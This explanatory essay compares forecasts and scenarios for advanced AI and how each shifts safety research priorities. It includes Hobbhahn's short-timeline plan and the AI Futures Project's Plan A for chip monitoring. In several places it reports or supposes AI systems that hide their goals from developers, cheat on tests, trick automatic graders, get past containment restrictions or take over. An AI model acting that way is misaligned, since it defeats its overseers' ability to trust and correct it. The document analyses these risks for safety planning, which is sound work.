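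In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons why building powerful AI may also depend on the outside world. Developers of driverless cars or booking agents have to wait for real failures to learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Narayanan thinks AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as driverless cars did for decades.

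Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* takes this to mean that each advance in AI must wait until people are widely using the previous one. It adds that AI might get around this delay if becoming superhuman at coding requires it to learn general skills such as planning, which could let it pick up other work with much less feedback.

Coding agents have shown that AI can improve a lot on problems that can be checked automatically. The real-world limit is therefore less convincing for AI research itself than for running a business or treating patients, which a superintelligence would also have to master.

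AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* treats self-improvement as the largest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about what AI can't do no longer apply. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed self-improvement in their original essay, because they think AI can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. But they concede in their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

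The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor think few tasks are like chess, where huge amounts of calculation give a machine a decisive advantage. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are close to the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability includes training and tools, and that a good team with fairly simple tools can already predict almost everything that is predictable. Forecasting contests can test the forecasting prediction, but the persuasion prediction is harder to score because a donor whom an AI persuades to give to charity hasn't clearly acted against her own interests.

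By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were separating their claims more carefully. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they explained that slow adoption supports their view of jobs but not their view of misuse, since a criminal doesn't need to reorganize a company before using AI. Their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI and on how well society prepares. They also acknowledged mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck, citing Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. However, they pointed out that the "single prompt" was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs.

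### What both sides accept

At a two-day workshop in July 2025, people from both camps looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed but found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then drafted a list of shared beliefs. In November 2025 Asterisk published eleven of them in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen wrote with Carlini, Narayanan and Kapoor.

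Most of the agreement depends on the term "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that it won't be one if strong AGI arrives and companies deploy it within the next decade. They also expect AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but neither side would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Both consider alignment unsolved and think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

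Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of an AI system and its surroundings together, so they don't think a company could build it in a laboratory. They also expect that, for at least 50 years, people will do many jobs better than the best AI. The other side of the debate thinks strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten years.

In the joint text, everyone thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. A year later, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave roughly even odds of AI that capable before 2028. The two camps now disagree about the near future as well, so events in the next two years can provide more evidence about which of them is right.

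### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a future in which no AI seizes power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. Once AI can do these things better or more cheaply, institutions can neglect what people want with little consequence for themselves.

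No one has to act maliciously for this to happen. A company replaces its managers with AI because its competitors have done so. Its profits then pay for lobbying, which leads to laws that make it easier to leave decisions to AI. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep ordinary citizens healthy, educated and content, as in some oil states, which depend little on their taxpayers. People can still vote, but they can no longer back up their votes by refusing to work or pay taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become permanent and might even end in human extinction.

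People may notice the problem and still not solve it. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners can ask them to predict the problem and help solve it, but each owner may prefer to keep competing. People who own little have no AI working for them on anything like the same scale. The argument is therefore strongest where competition is intense and ownership is concentrated. Good taxes and laws could weaken it a lot if governments introduce them while citizens still have the leverage to demand them.

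This scenario is compatible with the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They think controlling AI will be a growing part of people's jobs. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to fear that this control would become a formality, because a company that waits for a person to check each decision would fall behind.

### How institutions build their scenarios

Institutional planners usually start with a list of uncertainties and combine them, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present and asked what would happen next. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses two main variables. The first is whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly or fails to, in which case progress levels off. The second is whether development is concentrated in one dominant actor or spread across several. The report has five scenarios, each with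 two endings.

To develop its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations began with 25 uncertainties and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make the whole AI research process at least three times as fast. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

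The team dropped some combinations for reasons unrelated to their likelihood. For example, it left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, don't lead to large-scale misuse. It considered such futures plausible but less useful to policymakers. The share of the ten endings that are bad is therefore not an estimate of the chance of disaster.

In the Plateau scenario, good training data runs out, investment dries up, and by late 2026 AI has nearly stopped improving. One company then spends everything on a final, huge training run. If the run fails, AI becomes a cheap and useful tool and most people have time to adapt. If it succeeds, an open-weight rival matches the new model within four months, and by 2028 criminals are using modified copies for a wave of automated hacking. In another scenario, Big AI, agents are capable but still need human oversight,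 and a few companies control them.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) helps British officials test policies. For its first set of scenarios, in 2023, the office combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted to choose five. The 2026 edition scores each of six uncertainties from 1 to 5.

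| Scenario | Capability | Distribution of AI | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score is good for security but bad for labour displacement. The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have equally capable AI but very different results. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, companies automate whole jobs, and only half of the displaced workers find new ones. People there still approve major decisions, but they override AI less and less, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

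Take-Off resembles AI 2027 but is set two years later. Both include a leaked memo and an AI that hides its goals. The office assumes the British government takes no new action in any scenario, so some of the bad outcomes show what might happen without such action.

Six scores from 1 to 5 allow 15,625 combinations, but none of the five scenarios combines very capable AI with low adoption. The Government Office for Science generally assumed that better AI leads to more adoption, though it accepts that law, culture or scarce computing power could prevent this. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag behind capability, so an official who tests a policy only against these five scenarios would miss the future they consider most likely.

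The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has a simpler set of scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The British office deliberately gives no probabilities, but the Forecasting Research Institute has asked a panel of experts how likely a similar range of scenarios is. In 2025 the experts gave, on average, a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030 and 28% to slow progress, leaving about half for something in between. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

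### The assumptions side by side

The table compares the scenarios on the six assumptions that separate them most.

| Scenario | When AI automates coding | Does AI speed up research? | Adoption | Leading developers | Does AI pursue its own goals? | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | March 2027 | Enormously | Very fast after superintelligence | One US company, China close behind | Yes, secretly | Oversee the leader but keep racing |
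| AI as Normal Technology | No date | Yes, within outside limits | Decades | Not central | People keep control | Prepare for shocks through ordinary policy |
| Gradual Disempowerment | No date | Not essential | Broad, because of competition | Not central | Not necessary | Come to depend less on citizens |
| Plateau | Agents are routine by 2026 but limited | Too little to prevent a slowdown | Years | Many | No | Cooperate loosely |
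| Big AI | Agents still need oversight | Computing power sets the pace | Fast | A few companies | People keep oversight | US restricts open models |
| Slow Burn | Nearly all code by 2030 | Somewhat | Limited | US narrowly ahead of China | Rarely a serious problem | Compete through trade controls |
| Open Frontier | Nearly all code by 2030 | Somewhat | Moderate | Many companies and countries | Occasionally | Split into US and Chinese blocs |
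| Augmented Growth | All code by 2030 | Yes, with diminishing returns | Fast, with people involved | Several US companies | Mostly not | Allies share safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | All code from 2029 | Yes, with diminishing returns | Very fast, with few people involved | Two US companies | Mostly not | Cooperate little |
| Take-Off | By 2029 | Enormously | Fast | One US partnership, China close behind | Yes, secretly | Join an arms race |

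The coding date in AI 2027 is for the superhuman coder, while the date in the British scenarios is for AI writing the code, a much weaker milestone.

### Observations that would tell them apart

Automated coding separates these scenarios less than one might expect, since AI writes nearly all code even in Slow Burn. If a leading company dismissed most of its engineers and still improved its products faster, that would be more informative. So far, the evidence from software development fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture better, because Demirer and colleagues found that AI has increased the amount of code developers write far more than the number of releases.

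The Centre for Future Generations' threefold speed-up in research is a useful dividing line. A lasting speed-up above threefold would favour AI 2027 and Take-Off, while one that levelled off at about twofold because chips and data were scarce would favour Augmented Growth. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic are all below threefold, but METR measured how quickly models improved, which isn't quite the same as the speed of research.

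Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework holds even if AI improves itself, so faster research alone wouldn't refute it. A better test is whether models that have practised only inside AI companies also become good at messy outside work. The evidence from 2026, such as the agents' poor research in Kirgis and colleagues' test, supports their view but is limited. If a newer model passed that test without learning from years of use, the claim that AI must learn by doing would be in doubt.

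Fast progress in 2026 is strong evidence against Plateau, which predicted that improvement would have almost stopped by now and investors would have lost interest. AI revenue has exceeded even the forecast in AI 2027. Plateau did correctly predict routine coding agents and AI that learns to trick its automatic graders. Slow Burn and Open Frontier fit 2026 much better, because progress in both slows only after 2028.

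The share of working hours in which people use AI is the most useful measure of adoption. If it rose from a few percent to 20% within two or three years, adoption would be far faster than the normal-technology view implies. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025, but user counts don't measure how much work people do with it. Revenue is better evidence because companies tend to stop paying for tools they don't use, and it suggests adoption is fast, at least in software.

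AI 2027 predicts that the first company to automate its research will pull away from the others. The actual gaps between the top American companies, and between them and China, are small, which favours scenarios with several leaders, such as Augmented Growth, over those with one or two. But if progress accelerates, a lead that stays the same in months could still grow in ability. When research goes twice as fast, a two-month lead contains as much progress as a four-month lead did before.

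Both sides of the joint text expect misaligned behaviour to continue, and such behaviour alone doesn't show that an AI has goals of its own. In 2026 tests, agents cheated and got past restrictions meant to contain them. This is hard to reconcile with scenarios in which AI nearly always acts as intended, but an AI that breaks a rule to get a better score may have no goal beyond the score. The scenarios in AI 2027 and Take-Off depend on an AI that pursues the same unassigned goal in many unrelated tasks and hides it from its developers. Catching an AI doing that would be much stronger evidence for these scenarios than any amount of cheating on tests.

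Events would move closer to AI 2027 if governments pooled the computing power of rival companies, and closer to Augmented Growth if they adopted shared international standards with real inspections. China apparently hasn't merged its companies' work, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic doesn't fit either scenario well.

Gradual disempowerment would show up first in economic statistics, as workers received a smaller share of national income and paid a smaller share of taxes. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson, who had pointed to average economic growth, unemployment below 5% and rising employment even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. These figures show no broad loss of economic influence so far, but a loss that began with young people would be slow to appear in them, because companies can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone.

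## How the scenarios change safety priorities

Some safety work takes years to produce results, so researchers and funders have to choose between projects before they know which of these scenarios is right. For each scenario, they can estimate how likely it is and how much difference a project would make in it, then multiply the two. The project's value is the sum of these products over all the scenarios.

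### A quick project and a slow one

In an invented example, a quick project makes a difference of 10 if AI arrives fast and 2 if it arrives slowly. A project that takes many years to mature makes no difference if AI arrives fast and a difference of 8 if it arrives slowly. If p is the chance of the fast scenario, the values are

quick project: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

slow project: 0p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 8p.

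The two are equal when p is 37.5%, so the quick project wins only if the fast scenario is more likely than that.

A revised timeline can therefore change which project to choose. Someone who followed Lifland's forecasts between December 2025 and November 2026, and raised their probability of the fast scenario from 10% to 50%, would have had to switch from the slow project to the quick one.

| Chance of the fast scenario | Quick project | Slow project | Best share of a whole field for quick work |
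|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 7.2 | 13% |
| 30% | 4.4 | 5.6 | 38% |
| 37.5% | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 50% | 6 | 4 | 69% |
| 70% | 7.6 | 2.4 | 91% |

The last column is for a funder or research field that can do both kinds of work. It assumes that value grows with the square root of the number of people on a project, since each of the first few people usually adds more than the hundredth. Under that assumption, a field should move people gradually as the odds change and keep some on each kind.

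A wrong choice loses more the further the true chance is from the threshold. Choosing the quick project loses only 1.2 if the true chance is 30%, but 4.4 if it is 10%. The example leaves out what a researcher loses by switching projects, which is a lot for someone five years into a slow one.

A project that is fairly useful in both scenarios can beat two specialized ones. If it made a difference of 6 in either scenario, it would be the best choice whenever the chance of the fast scenario was between 25% and 50%. People who are very unsure about timelines have good reason to look for such projects.

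### Should fast scenarios get extra weight?

Some people argue that safety work makes more difference if transformative AI arrives soon, so fast scenarios should get more weight than their probability alone would give them. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research nonprofit Forethought, examines this argument for scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

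One argument for giving extra weight to scenarios where transformative AI arrives soon is that few people would be ready. Forethought expects no major US government investment in safety research and no binding international agreement on such AI by the end of 2027, so each prepared person would matter more. The risk of an AI takeover is also higher if AI arrives fast, which leaves more risk to reduce. A third argument is that the important decisions are close. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, thinks the outcome may come down to a few decisions made quickly and under pressure. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), he says people whose median forecast is later than his should still consider his timeline at least plausible, for example more than 10% likely, so there should be a plan for it.

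On the other hand, Forethought points out that money, researchers and knowledge all grow with time. The effective altruism community, which supports a lot of AI safety work, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. After eight more years at that rate, it would have two to six times its current resources. If AI arrives in 2027, the community will probably have plenty of money from its investments in AI companies but too little time to train people who could use it. However, governments and other donors would also have those eight years to get involved, so the community's own contribution might matter less.

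Forethought points out that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, which people usually leave out. It guesses that the future without a takeover would be 30% to 50% better if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a slower takeoff makes it harder for a few people to seize power. Reducing takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

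It also guesses that the 2035 future is 55% to 90% better than the 2045 one, mainly because it expects China and other authoritarian countries to have more influence by 2045. This is both a forecast and a political judgement, and anyone who rejects it should give the 2045 scenario more weight.

Forethought suggests that the timelines people should focus on depend on what they can offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably concentrate on shorter timelines, and funders on somewhat longer ones. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups or improving public debate, can probably achieve most if transformative AI takes more than ten years to arrive. This is more convincing than giving everyone the same answer, because a security engineer can start tomorrow, while a foundation may need years to spend a billion dollars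 well. The argument that fast scenarios are neglected also weakens as more people come to expect them, as many did in 2026.

Changing plans too often also has drawbacks. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that anyone who changes strategy with every new model should have allowed for more powerful models from the start. A commenter agreed in part, but thought the real mistake was planning around a median year instead of a whole distribution. The commenter's view fits the decision rule better, because a median of 2030 is compatible with either a 5% or a 35% chance of AI arriving by 2027, which can favour different work.

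### What fast scenarios favour

Hobbhahn imagines an AI company asking him for a plan. The company is certain that it will build AGI by 2027 and promises to follow his advice, but won't accept a delay of more than three months. Hobbhahn assumes that safety researchers will make no major breakthroughs and that governments will sign no major treaties. He calls his plan a minimum and compares it to fitting a car with brakes without considering airbags or seatbelts.

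His plan's basic requirements are that the company keeps its model weights secure and that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research isn't successfully deceiving the company.

Security comes early because other safety work achieves little if somebody can steal the model and run it without the safeguards, as China does in AI 2027. Hobbhahn wants companies to reach at least the fourth of the five security levels in a RAND report by the time AI can replace a top researcher. He doubts a company could do everything the fifth level requires within two or three years, so it would have to choose which measures to take. Some take years to build, so work on them has to start before they seem necessary. He also suggests giving a company's security staff each new model about three months before its release, so they can use it to find weaknesses.

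The second requirement matters because Hobbhahn wants AI to do most of the safety research. Once a company has AI as good as its top researchers, he hopes the company could use it to do 100 years' worth of human safety research in less than a year. The results would help make the next model safe. The plan only works if people can trust the AI doing the research, so he gives high priority to learning when and why models deceive people. For example, he suggests searching 100 million real responses for signs of scheming.

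He also wants companies to keep AI's written reasoning readable and honest, even if that doubles the cost of ordinary uses and quintuples the cost of high-stakes ones. He doesn't want to rely on basic research into how models work inside, because it may not be ready in time. Researchers might do better to write 100 detailed project proposals that AI could later carry out.

The weakest part of this plan is the hope that AI will become good at safety research soon enough. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test managed the engineering but not the research. If AI learns to write code well before it learns to judge research, companies could speed up their capability research before AI can help much with the harder safety problems. Safety researchers can partly prepare for this by turning vague problems into ones with clear tests, though some of the most important problems may have no clear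 test.

Hobbhahn's plan also leaves most of the work to AI companies. In a reply to his post, a reader argued that the US government might react suddenly, as it has to other threats to national security, and called for a second plan that relies on the government. This plan would include demonstrations of dangerous abilities, briefings for senior officials, and draft agreements that a frightened government could use at once. It would also cover what the other companies should do if one gets far ahead. In *The scramble*, a president asks AI companies to slow down near dangerous thresholds and learns that some have no good plan for doing so. Somebody has to write such plans before the emergency, while there is still time.

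### What slower scenarios favour

With more time, people can do work that takes years to produce results. Forethought's examples are getting students interested in AI safety, helping candidates for junior political offices who may later hold senior ones, and building up AI safety research in China. A student who starts university in 2026 will probably contribute nothing by 2027 but could be running a laboratory by 2045.

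Basic theory also benefits from more time, but the case for it doesn't depend entirely on slow timelines. *Short timelines don't devalue long horizon research* (2025) argues that future AI could continue a research programme that people had barely begun. Without such unfinished programmes, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This is a good reason to write down a theory's aims and open questions clearly, but a weaker reason to spend five years on details that a capable AI might work out in a week.

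Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm of any kind. They would rather strengthen ordinary defences such as computer security and public health than restrict powerful AI to a few companies, because a system that depends on a few companies can fail all at once. Resilience is a good choice if AI spreads slowly and people keep control of it, but these defences would help much less if one company could build superintelligence within a year.

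Making AI obey its owners wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment, so the urgent work in that scenario is on taxes, ownership and political rights, while citizens still have some leverage.

| What the scenario assumes | Safety work it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI soon automates its own research | Security, tests for deception, emergency plans | There is little time, and stolen or deceptive AI undermines everything else |
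| Society takes decades to adopt AI | Resilience, accident records, professional standards | People can learn from failures and correct them |
| People lose influence without a takeover | Tax, ownership and political rights | Obedient AI doesn't solve the problem |
| A few companies control the best AI | Outside audits, whistleblower protection | The main danger may be the people in charge |
| Many groups have powerful AI | Defences against hacking and biological attacks | Nobody can supervise every user |

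Some of this work is useful in nearly every scenario. Better computer security protects model weights in a fast scenario and hospitals in a slow one. Capability tests help a company decide whether to trust a model and help a regulator who has ten years to write rules. Whistleblower protections cost little and give outsiders a chance to learn about whichever problem turns out to be real.

People sometimes call work robust when it only suits several versions of the same scenario. *Enough about AI timelines* describes a pause in AI development as a goal that makes sense in a wide range of scenarios, including ones where AI arrives sooner than expected. That is true as long as AI is dangerous, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a pause would delay useful technology and prevent little harm.

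### Plans for different amounts of political will

How much safety work is possible also depends on what governments and companies are willing to do. AI 2040: Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario of July 2026, describes the best plan its writers could think of and briefly considers four others. The plan letters A to D follow an earlier list by Ryan Greenblatt, which sorted plans by how much political will they need. Greenblatt is also one of the scenario's six named authors, listed in the forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes the plans in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

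| Plan | What happens | Who has to be willing |
|---|---|---|
| S | The world shuts down the development of more powerful AI | Governments, for decades |
| A | The US and China agree to slow down and check on each other | Both governments |
| B | The US sabotages rival projects to gain time | The US government |
| C | The leading company uses up its lead to work on safety | The leading company |
| D | Companies race to superintelligence | Nobody |

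Plan C resembles the slowdown ending of AI 2027. Hobbhahn's imagined company, which will accept a three-month delay, falls somewhere between Plans C and D. Mowshowitz thinks the world is still mostly on Plan D.

The plans favour different safety work. In Plan D, a researcher inside a company needs methods inexpensive enough that managers can accept them without losing the race. In Plan A, researchers can use methods that make AI much more expensive, because rivals must use them too. Work on checking an international agreement is essential to Plan A and nearly useless in Plan D. Someone choosing what to work on therefore needs to estimate how likely each plan is, as well as each date.

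### How Plan A would delay superintelligence

*AI 2040*, the post in which AI Futures Project announced the scenario, presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election, and the US adopts the plan in 2029. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without action by the American and Chinese governments, but their action delays it until 2040.

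The agreement depends on controlling chips. Few companies can design or manufacture advanced AI chips, so the two governments can take joint control of the supply. Inspectors then trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres, where each country can see what the other is doing. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but the group thinks engineers could have it ready in one or two years. The equipment would initially cost less than $10 billion and make each new data centre at most about 1% more expensive, according to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

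AI companies also have to publish how they train their models. This lets outside researchers look for dangers and lets other companies catch up, so that no single company controls the best AI. Kokotajlo doesn't want companies to publish their model weights or their customers' conversations.

The plan also prepares for the agreement to collapse. After ten years both countries would have far more chips than before, so a new race would be faster and more dangerous than the one they had stopped. The US therefore builds its new data centres in Mongolia, and China builds its new ones in Canada. If the agreement fails, each country can destroy its data centres before its rival seizes them, and both return to a smaller stock of chips agreed in advance.

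The governments let AI improve step by step during the early 2030s, then stop in the middle of the decade at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems, in guarded data centres, then work on how to make superintelligence safe. Researchers first use them to develop AI they can trust to do honest safety research. That AI then does most of the work, amounting to tens of billions of researcher-years. Researchers hope to end up with a different kind of AI that they can prove important facts about mathematically.

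Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve the problem in ten years. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could solve it in a few years. Adding researchers to a problem brings diminishing returns, so they would achieve much less than one might expect from their number and speed. They would still achieve far more than people could in the three months that Hobbhahn's imagined company would allow.

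Kokotajlo thinks three months is too short, largely because an AI that understood its situation could hide its faults until it was too late to correct them. Researchers would also probably have to stop and start again several times on the way to superintelligence, and some safe methods might take longer.

The decade wouldn't feel slow to the people living through it. In the story, the economy is growing about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37. The government pays everyone a dividend from the proceeds.

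### Why not wait longer?

An even longer delay would give researchers more time, but the agreement might not last. Alexander points out in *Introducing Plan A* that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. A much longer slowdown would also give a country with hidden chips time to reach an intelligence explosion, which the group calculates would take more than ten years using the missing 1.5%. Eventually, better chips and algorithms would let small groups train dangerous AI on ordinary research computers.

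*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by a coauthor of the plan, argues that how people use a slowdown in AI development matters more than how long it lasts. A well-run slowdown of five years could reduce the risk more than a poorly run one of ten. Safety researchers need to study systems similar to the ones that will eventually be dangerous, so ten years of work on AI from before 2017, when researchers invented the transformer design behind today's language models, might have been mostly wasted. Researchers also need AI's help, and permission to use safer methods that require more computing power. A slowdown that came too early could do harm by using up political support before it was most needed.

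The same co-author considers how openly companies should share their research. Openness helps people judge whether AI is safe, but it also helps anyone running a secret project.

| Policy | Progress that secret projects could use | Safety-relevant information the wider world gets |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly all research | 38% | 90% |
| Let isolated inspectors publish edited reports | 24% | 40% |
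| Let almost nothing out | 7% | 0% |

The co-author estimates, without experimental support, that publishing nearly everything gives away about five times as much progress as the strictest policy but lets outsiders check nearly all the safety claims. It also weakens the incentive to do safety research, because companies earn little from developing methods that rivals can copy immediately. The co-author would therefore have governments pay for the work.

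### What a story can test

The AI Futures Project used the scenario to test its policy. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains that the writers let America be wise and determined, but required every other country to behave believably, including by cheating when that was in its interest. They then worked through each year and looked for ways the agreement might fail. Writing a story means deciding what happens when one country finds that some chips are missing, which a normal policy paper can leave out when it recommends inspections.

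While writing AI 2027, the group tried and failed to make a longer pause believable. It managed one in Plan A partly by starting the agreement before AI takes over AI research, and partly by assuming that America would want it. The story is therefore a fair test of whether an agreement could survive Chinese cheating, but not of whether an American government would propose one, the step many critics find least believable.

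*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes a related criticism from Richard Ngo, who helped the group improve the plan. He calls the plan an optimistic forecast and says readers can't easily tell what the writers want from what they included for realism. The transfer of power to AI in 2040 is an important example. Ngo would prefer a much slower transfer, and Mowshowitz says the writers would too. A supplement explains which parts are aims and which are guesses, but most readers will never see it.

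### The odds

Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something similar at 5% to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He recommends the plan because he considers the alternatives worse.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives a 95% chance of a great future if the world follows the plan well for ten years, 50% with a crude limit on computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. Another co-author estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously weaken within its first ten years.

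As a rough calculation, suppose that the 95% applies if the agreement lasts, and that a collapse leaves the world no worse off than a race would have. The chance of a great future is then 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20%, or 57.5%. If every collapse ended in disaster, it would be 47.5%, still more than twice the 20% for racing. The case for trying Plan A therefore depends much less on how long the agreement lasts than on the 20% estimate for racing. Someone who gave racing a 60% chance of turning out well, and expected a collapse to be disastrous, should prefer to race.

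Under the decision rule, an unlikely plan can also deserve a lot of work. With the 57.5% figure, raising the chance of Plan A by 1 percentage point would raise the chance of a great future by 0.375 points. Few safety projects could plausibly do as much. But these estimates come from people who spent a year on the plan, and nobody knows how to raise its chance by a whole point.

The group's newer forecasts leave less time than the story assumes. In the story, the government acts in 2029, before superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. By November 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to take over AI research in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed it. If they are right, the agreement in the story comes too late to prevent the intelligence explosion, and anyone working on Plan A would need a rougher version ready before the next presidential election.

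### What the critics dispute

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds the scenario implausible because he doesn't think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Mowshowitz accepts that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away should oppose the plan. The disagreement is about the forecast, so no improvement to the policy would settle it.

The political objections are harder for supporters to dismiss. One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement thought that politicians wouldn't naturally connect AI with China, and asked why the government in the story doesn't take over the AI companies, since the public dislikes them and the law might allow it. Others doubt that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centres. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China among the obstacles. Kokotajlo told Axios that recommending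 a good plan was worthwhile even if the audience probably wouldn't listen.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, suggests with low confidence that AI incidents are becoming alarming enough to frighten governments into such an agreement. It also notes that AI could help enforce the agreement later but would be little help at the start, when trust is lowest. Inspections can only produce evidence, and *What Plan A cannot verify* argues that somebody still has to decide whether a few missing chips are an accounting error or the first sign of a secret project.

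Some critics of Plan A want a stricter plan. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, expects people and AI working together on safety to reach wrong answers and go ahead anyway. He still calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, and he thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S, a complete shutdown. AI Futures Project prefers Plan A partly because it expects a shutdown to be less stable, though one of its members conceded in the comments on its post that Plan S might be better.

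Another commenter there thought publishing AI research was a serious mistake, because someone might discover a way to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and limits on large data centres would then be useless. The commenter wanted secrecy laws like those for nuclear weapons, with American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. Someone replied that both governments would then know the method and could each use it in secret. This is a difficulty for both sides, because every version of the plan relies on dangerous AI needing a lot of chips. A third proposal would let algorithms improve but restrict the supply of chips much more severely. Its supporter thought this could gain 15 to 30 years.

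Greenblatt doesn't expect Plan A to happen as written, but he thinks a partial version would still help. People choosing what to work on now can develop its parts separately. Kokotajlo recommends that engineers build monitoring devices, tools for inspecting data centres without exposing customers' data, and equipment that lets chips run AI models but not train them. He suggests that people in policy work on tracking chips and limiting the share of their computing power that companies use for research, for example to 20%. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies before inviting China to do the same. *Additional research for Plan A* also calls for better estimates of what a secret project could achieve, and for scenarios about plans that are less desirable but easier to carry out.

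### Has anyone changed course?

There is little evidence that funders, institutes or researchers changed their safety work because of a scenario. The clearest evidence involving funding is Alexander's remark in *Introducing Plan A* that he had recently recommended grants to organizations developing ways to monitor data centres. But he doesn't say that the scenario was the reason for the grants, and he was already involved in this work, having co-written AI 2027 and contributed to Plan A.

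Hobbhahn's post may have had some effect. In January 2025 he suggested a prize for the best plan for short timelines, and six months later a post announcing a "Contest for Better AGI Safety Plans" linked to his. A post on the research that Open Philanthropy, a large AI safety funder, wanted to support also linked to it. People had evidently read Hobbhahn, but the links don't show that he changed anyone's priorities. He also wrote before AI 2027 appeared, and he based his timeline partly on OpenAI's new reasoning models.

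The scenarios changed what some of their writers worked on. The AI Futures Project moved from forecasting to planning and spent most of a year on Plan A. Staff at Lightcone, the organization that runs the forum LessWrong, also spent many months on it. Outside this circle, the best-known reader is Vice President JD Vance, who read AI 2027 according to Axios, but that doesn't show he acted on it.

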